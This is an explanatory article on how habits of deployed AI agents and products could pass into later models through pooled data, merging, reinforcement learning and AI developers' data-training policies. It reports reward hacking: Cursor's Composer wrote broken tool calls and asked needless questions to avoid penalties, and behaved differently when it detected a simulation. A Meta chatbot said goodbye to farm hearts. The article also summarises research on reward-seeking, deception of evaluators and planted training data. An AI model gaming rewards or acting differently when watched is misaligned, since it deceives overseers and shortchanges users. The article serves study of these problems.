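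These calculations treat all records as interchangeable, but a language model's behaviour depends on the situation. If Larkline is the only one of 20 firms whose customers call to cancel subscriptions, no other firm's records cover that situation, and the steering could pass on undiluted. The number of examples may then matter more than their share of the data. Gilestro cites an experiment in which about 250 planted documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on 20 times more data than the smallest. The examples still have to be selected for the training set. If a habit appears in one record in 10,000, a developer who samples 10,000 records has a 63% chance of including at least one example.

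### Combining models without losing their strengths

Some methods of combining models don't dilute what each does best. In what Gilestro calls a union, each item keeps the strength it has in whichever parent holds it most strongly, so some test must identify that parent. Routing keeps the specialist models separate and sends each question to the one trained for it. The common practice, however, is to average the models' weights. This shrinks a change found in only one of 20 models to a twentieth of its size, although averaging weights isn't the same as averaging outputs.

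Gilestro tested this on language models by training three specialists, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. On hard tasks, with a model of 7 billion parameters, the averaged model answered 41% of questions correctly, no better than the best single specialist. Routing scored 50% and did better in all three training runs. On easier tasks, with a model of half a billion parameters, the averaged model scored 65%, against 59% for the best specialist. Averaging reduces accuracy the most when a skill is hard and only one parent has it.

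Merging fails badly when the parents have learned to answer the same question in different ways. In small image classifiers, raising the share of classes on which two parents had learned contradictory labels cut the merged model's accuracy from 97% to 3%. Merging still worked when the parents had learned different things that didn't conflict. Two networks that had each forgotten the other's classes scored about 50% alone and 95.5% when merged, even after training apart for 6.4 times as long as their original training. The same pattern appeared in language models, where two specialists learned opposite rules for questions such as "sort this list", which don't state the direction. The merged model scored 2% to 16% on those questions, compared with 23% to 25% for either parent.

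The damage from merging can also build up across generations. Gilestro ran three lines of language models for six generations and taught each line one new skill per generation. Lines that had to merge with one another every generation fell from 65% accuracy to 27%. Lines that never merged ended at 80%, and lines that could refuse a merge at 79%. Conflicting answer formats made each merge more harmful, but the timing of the collapse did not follow the timing of the conflict.

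Larkline and the clinic's booking service conflict in this way, since one resists a request to cancel and the other carries it out. But if a developer trains on both firms' records, rather than averaging two sets of weights, and the records include each firm's instructions, the model can learn when to do which. *Select and Improve* (2026) offers some support, as its experiments show that RL can teach a model to use different strategies from the pretraining data for different problems, whereas earlier work had mostly described convergence on a single strategy. If the developer removes the instructions, the two requests look alike and the model is more likely to blend the two habits.

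The inheritance model also assumes exact copying, but trained networks don't copy exactly. In Gilestro's tests, networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data, and an image generator concentrated probability on the most common items. A habit at 5% in the pool could therefore end up above or below 5% in the next model, even before the developer filters the data.

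### Which habits varied training favours

Averaging describes a model that imitates pooled records, whereas RL reinforces a model's own attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for RL. Attempts take the place of parents, and each attempt's score determines how much it counts. A trait that is more common among high-scoring attempts spreads even if the reward has nothing to do with it. If the agent flatters callers more often in calls that end well, rewarding good endings will increase flattery. The paper's estimates closely followed the changes measured in models trained with GRPO, an RL method that compares several attempts at the same task.

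Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which breaks down the change in a trait's frequency into the training pressures behind it. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward seeking, which means working out what the scorer rewards and producing it.

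Simple counting shows why this could happen. If a developer trains a model for 1,000 steps in a single environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced in all 1,000. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced in only ten, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced in all 1,000. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. Reward-seeking loses this advantage if the model learns it separately in each environment, because reinforcement in one then doesn't carry over to the others.

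Neither the framework nor the toy model covers data pooled from many firms, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. If a developer built RL environments from the work of hundreds of firms, Larkline's offer of a free month would be reinforced in very few of them, while habits that raise scores at most firms would be reinforced throughout. Some of these habits would be useful, such as checking a customer's record before answering, but others might not be, such as sounding certain because graders prefer it. Adding firms would therefore protect the clinic from Larkline's script but not from these shared habits. Imitating pooled data leaves a shared habit at about its average level across firms, whereas RL could push it above the level at any single firm.

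The evidence that RL produces reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Both tests compare models before and after more RL, so neither shows whether variety matters.

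Real training is also more complicated than one continuous RL run. Later steps, such as the merging and fine-tuning that the K2 Team used, could shrink a trait that RL had favoured.

### Success over several generations

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) extends the measure of success beyond the current generation. In its model, AIs design their own successors, and an AI's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans allocate to its descendants.

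Suppose design A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while design B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After three generations, A's line is still at 3 (3 × 1 × 1), while B's has reached 4 (1 × 2 × 2) and doubles every generation. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. A line with a lower exponent than the whole population eventually shrinks to a negligible share, however well it did at first.

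Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, and can even fall towards zero, because an AI can design worse successors. Harris proves that fitness climbs to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that only ever reproduces itself. The locked copies keep good designs from being lost. But if deceiving human evaluators also adds to fitness, evolution selects for deception as well as ability. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. Customer satisfaction is a human judgement, so a developer who gave more weight to data from well-liked firms would risk rewarding deception too.

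The model fits pooled training poorly because each AI in it has exactly one parent and can't communicate with or learn from other AIs. Harris points out that the growth formula works for a line of descent but not for a trait in general, because a trait can also enter from outside the line. With a shared base model, traits enter from outside at every release, so a bankrupt firm's traits can persist after its lineage ends.

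### Whether more customers mean more data

The calculations for pooled firms took each firm's share of the data as given. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright study how those shares come to differ. A firm with more customers collects more data, which it uses to improve its product and attract still more customers. The size of the resulting lead depends partly on the learning curve, or how much the product improves with each additional record. If records beyond the first million improve it very little, a firm with ten million records is only slightly ahead of a rival with one million.

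Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improve the product for everyone, from learning within users, where a product gets better for a customer the longer that customer uses it. With a shared base model, Larkline keeps its notes on individual callers, but what the developer learns from Larkline's calls can go into the next base model, which Larkline's rivals also use. A growing firm might therefore influence the next model more without increasing its lead, and the developer would gain the most.

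In Hagiu and Wright's model, firms learn from their customers' data, which improves the product. Neither condition is certain to hold for a shared base model, because some contracts forbid training on customer data and some habits help only the firm that developed them.

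## Contracts and data policies: whose use may be trained on

A developer may put Larkline's calls into a training set only if its contract with Larkline allows it. Suppose Larkline runs its agent on Claude through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets a firm's software send requests to a model. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". Customer content covers Larkline's instructions, what the callers say and what the model answers. The steering therefore can't pass to the next Claude model through training on these calls unless Larkline agrees.

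### Business accounts and personal accounts

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft's GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells the coding assistant Copilot, have similar training policies. By default, they don't train on business customers' data, but they do train on what people send from personal accounts unless those people switch this off. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations in personal ChatGPT accounts and tasks in its coding agent Codex, but it doesn't train on data from the API or business versions of ChatGPT unless the organisation opts in. In Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, Google promises not to train on customers' data without their permission or instruction. It made a similar promise when it began selling OpenAI's models to selected businesses in October 2026, as Pogorelec reports in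 *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026).

Paying for a personal subscription doesn't put a user under the rules for business customers. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers share data by default, as free users do. For developers who use Google's Gemini API, however, the rules do depend on payment. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google uses prompts and replies from the free quota to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. Google does not use paid traffic to improve its products. In the 2025 version of those terms, activating a billing account placed all of a developer's use under the paid rules, including any use that was still free.

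Google's consumer Gemini app has the most elaborate rules. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that reviewers read some chats and suggest better answers, which Google uses to improve later responses. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. The main control is the Keep Activity setting.

| Kind of use | Service | Default | How to change it | How long the company keeps records |
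|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Claude Free, Pro, Max | User chooses | Privacy settings | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Consumer | ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Training | Data controls | OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days after the user clears them, with exceptions |
| Consumer | Gemini app | Training | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months, or 72 hours with the setting off; reviewed chats up to three years |
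| Consumer | Copilot Free, Pro, Pro+ | Training | Privacy settings | – |
| Free developer | Gemini API, unpaid quota | Training | Activate billing | – |
| Paid developer | Gemini API, paid | No training | – | – |
| Paid developer | OpenAI API | No training | Organisation's owner opts in | 30 days, or not at all for eligible customers |
| Paid developer and enterprise | Claude API, Team, Enterprise | No training | Customer opts in | At least 30 days for the most capable models, with some exceptions |
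| Enterprise | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise | No training | Organisation opts in, where possible | Until the user deletes them; OpenAI lets Enterprise owners set a limit of 90 days or more |
| Enterprise | Google Cloud | No training | Customer gives permission | Limited periods; eligible customers can arrange for none |
| Enterprise | Copilot Business, Enterprise | No training | – | Depends on the contract |

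ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, reproduces the clause that sets the 30-day limit for OpenAI's API. The clause makes an exception for safety.

### How Anthropic and GitHub brought in individual users

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user had turned this on. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) announced that it would ask everyone on the Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats, including people who use the coding agent Claude Code with those accounts. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to answer in a pop-up window. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The change did not apply to Claude for Work, the government and education versions, or the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

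Anthropic presents its new policy as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because it allows training unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions fit, since users had to answer, but those who wanted to refuse now had to turn the setting off. The switch affects how much data Anthropic collects, because people often leave settings unchanged.

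For users who agree, Anthropic also keeps new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days. This could matter as much as the permission itself, because the chats remain available for every model the developer starts in that time. Users can still keep a conversation out of future training by deleting it or changing the setting, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that the data stay in finished models and in training that has already begun.

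According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use consumer chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user has opted out of training. These models detect misuse, so a habit like Larkline's is unlikely to reach Claude itself this way.

GitHub's change went further because it also includes people who never respond. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained on data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ unless the user opts out, including prompts, Copilot's suggestions, code snippets and the surrounding context (GitHub, *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*). GitHub kept the opt-outs people had made under an earlier product improvement setting, and it excluded Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise.

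GitHub says it doesn't train on code stored in private repositories, which only their owners and people they invite can see. But it may train on what passes through Copilot while someone works on that code, so part of a private program can enter training when its author asks Copilot for help.

GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, but it promises not to give it to outside model providers for their own training. If Copilot runs on another company's model, data on how well that model served a programmer can therefore improve Microsoft's models without reaching that company.

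### Why a growing firm may contribute less

Base models can inherit from successful firms in particular only if those firms supply more of the training data than others do. Under these terms, a firm may well supply less as it grows. A start-up might begin on a free quota or its founders' personal subscriptions, where developers may train on its use. Once it has customers, it activates billing, buys business accounts and perhaps negotiates a contract under which the developer stores nothing. Its use then stops being available for training, just as its practices begin to prove profitable.

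In the worked example with three firms, suppose the travel agent and the shopping assistant pay for the API, while the tax-form helper still uses an unpaid quota. The pool then contains only the tax-form helper's replies. Of these, 5% end with an offer to do another task, the same rate as the base model, so the rate stays the same in the next model. The firms' AIs moved 10 points on average from the base model, but the covariance between data share and the habit is now −10 points, which cancels that shift. Commercial success affects the result only by making firms more likely to pay for exclusion.

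Much of the usage data that developers may train on comes from their own products, such as ChatGPT, the Claude and Gemini apps, and Copilot. No downstream firm stands between the model and the user in these products, so the traits that the data can carry come mostly from the developer's own instructions and tools. For example, the Nerdy personality spread mentions of goblins through OpenAI's models. More popular products produce more of this data because more people use them and leave the setting that allows training on. An app with 100 million free users can supply far more text than one with 10,000 well-paying business customers.

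This limits the direct route for Larkline's call transcripts, but it doesn't keep all company data out.

### How company data can still get in

The rules depend on the type of account, whatever the work is. If a Larkline manager pastes the agent's instructions into a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a better version, the consumer terms apply, and the instructions may enter training. They could reveal more than a call transcript, which shows only one application of the technique. Whole software projects can also leave a company through personal accounts, since Codex has a separate setting that allows OpenAI to train on the full environment in which Codex works. The terms don't show how much company work reaches OpenAI through personal accounts.

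Users who give feedback can also share much more than a rating. When a ChatGPT user rates a response, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. When Gemini users with Keep Activity off send feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and material from connected apps, and may keep them for up to three years.

Anthropic also makes an exception for feedback in its rule for business customers. It writes on its page about training for these customers that it stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. This excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied it into the chat. An organisation's owner can remove the feedback buttons. People who phone Larkline don't have these buttons, so the exception mainly affects employees who use Claude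 at their desks.

Before using feedback, Anthropic separates it from the identities of the user and the customer. This protects privacy but makes it harder to measure each firm's share of the data, and the Price equation requires that share.

Firms can also opt in to having their data used for training. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe a Development Partner Program, in which a customer turns on a setting that lets Anthropic train on the data the customer submits. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, some organisations that share their API traffic get free tokens in return, up to one million a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones. The limits are a quarter of that for customers on the lowest usage tiers.

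This offer appeals most to small firms. A firm that uses a million tokens a day on an eligible large model could get all of them free, while one that uses a billion would get only 0.1% free. The larger firm would also have to share a thousand times as much traffic for the same number of free tokens, unless it limited sharing to selected projects. OpenAI also excludes Enterprise customers and customers whose data it does not store. The programme therefore probably draws more on start-ups than on established companies, though OpenAI gives no breakdown of who takes part.

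A separate setting lets firms share the data they use to test and fine-tune their models. In return, OpenAI processes up to seven evaluation runs a week for free and charges less for running some of the resulting models. If Larkline shared this data, a model trained on it would learn the habit more directly than from ordinary traffic, because the examples would be more concentrated. The fine-tuning data would consist of Larkline's most successful calls, and the evaluations could contain a rule that gives a higher score when the subscriber stays.

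But Larkline might not be free to agree. OpenAI requires customers who share data to confirm that they have the necessary permissions, and the calls concern other companies' subscribers. Larkline would have to check its contracts with the gyms and phone networks first.

Most companies also store data with other software vendors, whose contracts may allow training on it. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) warns that older clauses allowing a vendor to "improve" or "enhance" its product can extend to training AI. It cites an analysis of data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts, in which 92% of AI contracts claimed rights to use data beyond what the service requires, compared with a market average of 63%. These rights include uses other than training, so the figure doesn't mean that 92% of vendors train on their customers' data.

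Even a vendor that trains on user data usually doesn't make a foundation model. A habit would reach one only if the vendor passed the records on, perhaps by selling them, or if a foundation model developer learned from the vendor's own model. Vendors that build on a foundation model, including Cursor, write their own terms for their users, so those users can't infer from the developer's promise to the vendor what the vendor itself may do with their data.

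A vendor also can't always change its terms quietly to allow training. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it collected data under one set of privacy promises and then changed them without clear notice.

### The dispute over zero data retention

A developer that promises not to train on a customer's data may still keep the data. Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't keep the customer's prompts or the model's replies after processing the request, so it can't train on them later.

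On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped allowing this for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) attributes the change to safety, because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and replies for 30 days and uses software to search them for patterns. Its employees can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as when a conversation is flagged, and a log records each access.

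The new contract clause overrides earlier promises of zero retention and lets Anthropic store data and review it for safety. The clause doesn't mention training, but Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a guide for companies that buy these models, says that Anthropic doesn't train on the stored data.

Many customers objected anyway. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes a consultant who describes an "almost allergic reaction". In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned companies that AI developers could absorb their know-how. Nadella argued that customers not only pay money but also give up the knowledge they must reveal to get useful answers. Three months earlier, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub had begun training on individual users' data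 by default.

OpenAI kept zero retention and advertised it. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, August 19, 2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across related requests while the records stay on the customer's infrastructure. In another version, OpenAI stores the records under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff would learn what kind of misuse the system had detected but wouldn't see the text.

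Anthropic soon responded with a similar system. Anthropic writes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it worked with more than 100 customers on a way to keep the records in storage the customers control. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the default retention period was still 30 days for covered models, including the new Claude Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time while Anthropic introduced the new system. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* made it sound as if Anthropic had abandoned the requirement completely.

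Some companies had meanwhile restricted which outside models their employees could use, and for which tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report from The Information, a technology news site, that customers feared developers would train on their intellectual property. Forlini describes companies turning to open models they can run themselves, which takes more expertise and can mean weaker performance. If the firms with the most valuable know-how are also the most cautious, the training data will lack the material through which a successful firm would influence the next model.

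These reports document fears that developers will train on customers' data, but no known case of it. Forlini also reports that data security experts worry developers can learn how their customers operate without training on the customers' text. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic both collect metadata about how business customers use their services, but don't train on it. OpenAI says it uses the metadata to understand how people use its services, and Anthropic says it collects metadata only in aggregated and anonymous form.

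Usage statistics couldn't contain the wording of Larkline's free-month offer. But they might show a developer that many firms use its model for cancellation calls, and prompt it to build an RL environment for those calls. If that environment rewarded keeping subscribers, it could teach a model to steer callers without using any of Larkline's records.

### What developers are known to have trained on

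The main evidence of what developers have actually trained on is their own statements. The training summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic publish under EU law confirm that both train on usage data, but they don't show how much any one company's use contributed.

*GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* (The Decoder, 2026) contains a rare report of the effect of usage data. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, said that internal tests with data from Microsoft employees had led to higher acceptance rates, meaning that programmers kept a larger share of Copilot's suggestions. This suggests that usage data can measurably improve how well a model suits its users. However, the article gives no figure for the improvement, and because the data came from the company's own staff, the tests don't show that a habit passed from one firm to another.

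Anthropic states that it has never trained on business data without explicit permission, which leaves open how much it has trained on with permission. OpenAI says that the data its API customers choose to share will help it identify usage patterns, measure quality and inform later evaluation and training. It could do all of this without including any particular customer's API calls in a training set.

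If a new Claude model started steering callers away from cancelling, Larkline's own calls would be an unlikely source because of its API contract. The behavior could still come from instructions that an employee had pasted into a personal account, or from similar calls from a competitor that had agreed to share its data.

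## Products retrained on their users' behaviour

A company that trains a model for its own product can learn directly from the product's users. Cursor does this with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and with Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. Its two published accounts describe in unusual detail how a user's reaction can change a model's weights.

### From a key press to new weights

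Tab predicts a programmer's next action whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If Tab is confident enough in the prediction, the editor displays it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, so a good model also has to recognise when to suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot once used a separate filter for this. A researcher found in 2022 that the filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead retrained the Tab model itself to avoid bad suggestions.

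The loop starts by turning a user's reaction into a label. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version in which the editor records a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. The editor therefore records a rejection even when a programmer likes the suggestion but types it out by hand.

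The label then becomes a reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. In the example Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so it is better to show the first but not the second. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would move the threshold to 40%. Cursor's real reward also takes into account how long the suggestion is and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

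Cursor then updates the model's weights with a policy gradient method. Tab's choices are partly random, so it may make different suggestions, or none, in similar situations. Training makes choices that earned a positive reward more likely and those that earned a negative one less likely. In learning to earn more reward, the model in effect learns to estimate the chance that a user will accept a suggestion, so Cursor doesn't have to supply that estimate.

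The calculation works only with data from the model being trained. Each update changes Tab's suggestions, so the old records show how people reacted to the previous version. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting its data took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. These figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If they used to accept 30 out of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 out of 79. The training seems to have mainly taught Tab when not to make a suggestion.

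### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains Composer mostly in simulated coding sessions, but the user is the hardest part of a session to simulate. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described a further training stage that uses real sessions.

In each cycle, software in the editor first records how people respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts them into rewards. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. Cursor then adjusts all of the model's weights and runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If no score has dropped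 significantly, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several versions in one day.

Learning from real users is less efficient than learning in simulation. In simulation, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and training compares the attempts, but a real user sees only one. A bad result could then mean that Composer performed badly or that the task was hard. Cursor needs large batches of data to average out this noise, so a popular product has an advantage because it can fill a batch quickly.

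The method also can't create a model from nothing. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad model, and without users there is no feedback. Composer first learns to reason and use tools in simulation, and live use refines it afterwards.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. Edits by the retrained model were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the length of the test or the margin of error. If users had previously complained after 10% of responses, a relative drop of 3.13% would bring that to about 9.7%. The changes are small, but a company that releases several versions a day could accumulate many of them.

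### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer also learned two habits that Cursor didn't want. The first was to write broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The model has to write a tool call in a precise format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by writing a broken call.

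Discarding an example from the training data favours whatever the example contains. Suppose Composer would fail at a task seven times out of ten, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for a valid attempt is −0.4, so training makes such attempts less likely. Broken calls that are discarded get no reward, so training never makes them less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 100%, some of the probability that valid attempts lose goes to broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and giving them negative rewards.

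The other habit was to ask clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its score, while asking a question avoided that penalty. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking about them. The Tab reward also gives a zero for doing nothing, but this is intentional because the programmer hasn't asked Tab for anything, whereas Composer's users have asked for work.

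Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. A well-balanced reward would discourage questions once the model asked too many, but a quirk that Cursor doesn't explain kept its reward from doing so. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also describes tests for the opposite fault, which consist of questions that the model should answer without editing any code.

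Users had not asked for either habit. Both came from how Cursor calculated the reward, just as OpenAI's goblins came from the reward for its Nerdy personality. If another developer had trained a model on Composer's sessions from that time, the model could have learned to ask unnecessary questions as well as to write useful code.

### Whether real users catch cheating

Cursor argues that real use makes reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the work, more likely but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat serves as a kind of bug report. Another reason to prefer real use, according to Cassano, is that Composer can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation, where it tries tricks that it doesn't use in production.

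The argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves. It didn't for the broken calls, because users' annoyance had no effect on training while Cursor discarded those examples. Cursor discovered the unnecessary questions through monitoring. Users may well have disliked both habits, but their dislike didn't correct the model until Cursor changed the reward.

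Monitoring also works in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor's monitoring agents found such cases without user complaints.

An experiment at Meta shows that users can even reward the cheating. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a reply. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one, so the researchers trained a separate model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive hearts, and used its predictions as a reward. They then compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much this reward counted alongside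 fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight of the "Love" reward | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation, sometimes in every reply. Each version answered at least a million real prompts, and this one still received the most hearts. The researchers discovered the problem by reading replies, and they measured the fall in helpfulness with a score based on paid annotators' judgements.

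The reward model was also bad at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. The chatbot's users could see the pointless goodbyes, but they can't correct for this weakness when they don't know the right answer.

Programmers face the same difficulty with faults that take time to show. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit contains a security hole that nobody finds for six months, it stays in the code and Cursor counts it as a success. Training on that measure would make similar edits more likely. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work. That should help with faults that show up when someone checks the result, but it wouldn't reveal the security hole any sooner.

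The harm can also fall on people whose reactions aren't used in the training. If Larkline retrained its agent on its managers' reactions, for example, the harm would fall on its callers.

### What acceptance rates measure

GitHub first optimised Copilot's code completions for the highest acceptance rate. According to its article *The road to better completions*, this could favour many short, simple suggestions. For example, a model can score well by proposing closing brackets, which almost everyone accepts. GitHub therefore also began to count the accepted characters that stay in the code. It reported that a new model scored 20% higher on that measure and had a 12% higher acceptance rate. An early version had learned to pad its completions with comments, until GitHub penalised unnecessary comments. The company behind Windsurf, another coding tool, reports that its new model led to 25–75%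 more accepted code, and dismisses the pursuit of acceptance rates as "accept rate proxy games".

GitHub has also published figures for a Copilot feature that, like Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit. GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model became too cautious because pull requests don't show the half-finished edits and changes of mind that come before them. Training on recordings of editing sessions by volunteers inside the company worked much better. For later versions, GitHub used RL with another AI model as the grader, so users' reactions didn't directly set the reward.

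Users' reactions determined which versions GitHub released. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and tries the best ones on a small share of real requests. Over the summer of 2025 it tested nearly 30, and none was good enough to replace the current version. This process resembles Lo and Zhao's agent-directed evolution, in which an outside evaluator picks among many variants.

If the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept, multiplying it by the number of suggestions shows how many they accepted in total:

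| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edits, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edits, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edits, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Programmers accepted many more suggestions after the first release in the table, but not after later ones, which raised the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions that people would have rejected. This helps anyone who dislikes interruptions, and users hid suggestions 25.6% less often after GitHub's November release. But a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model contributes more code.

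This also makes it hard to interpret the higher acceptance rates that GitHub reported in several programming languages after training on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot. GitHub had built its first models from public data and hand-written code samples, and it began adding the employees' interactions in the year before its 2026 announcement. GitHub doesn't say whether the new models also showed fewer suggestions, or whether it compared models that differed only in this data.

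### Learning from situations and from outcomes

Zed, which makes a code editor, trained its edit-prediction model Zeta2 on nearly 100,000 examples from users who had agreed to share data from open-source projects. The previous model had learned from about 500 hand-picked examples. Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* (2026) reports that Zeta2 has a 30% better acceptance rate than its predecessor. According to a later Zed post, the users' examples provide only the starting situation, such as the cursor position and the latest edits. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then predicts the next edit, and Zeta2 learns from that prediction instead of from what the user wrote.

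Zeta2 was trained on Claude's predictions for situations supplied by users, and it picked up an unwanted trait from Claude. It sometimes deleted characters that the user had just typed, as if they were a mistake. Zed traced this to Claude's tendency to tidy up the whole passage instead of continuing the user's work. Zed had to rewrite Claude's instructions extensively and give the model a more detailed history of recent edits.

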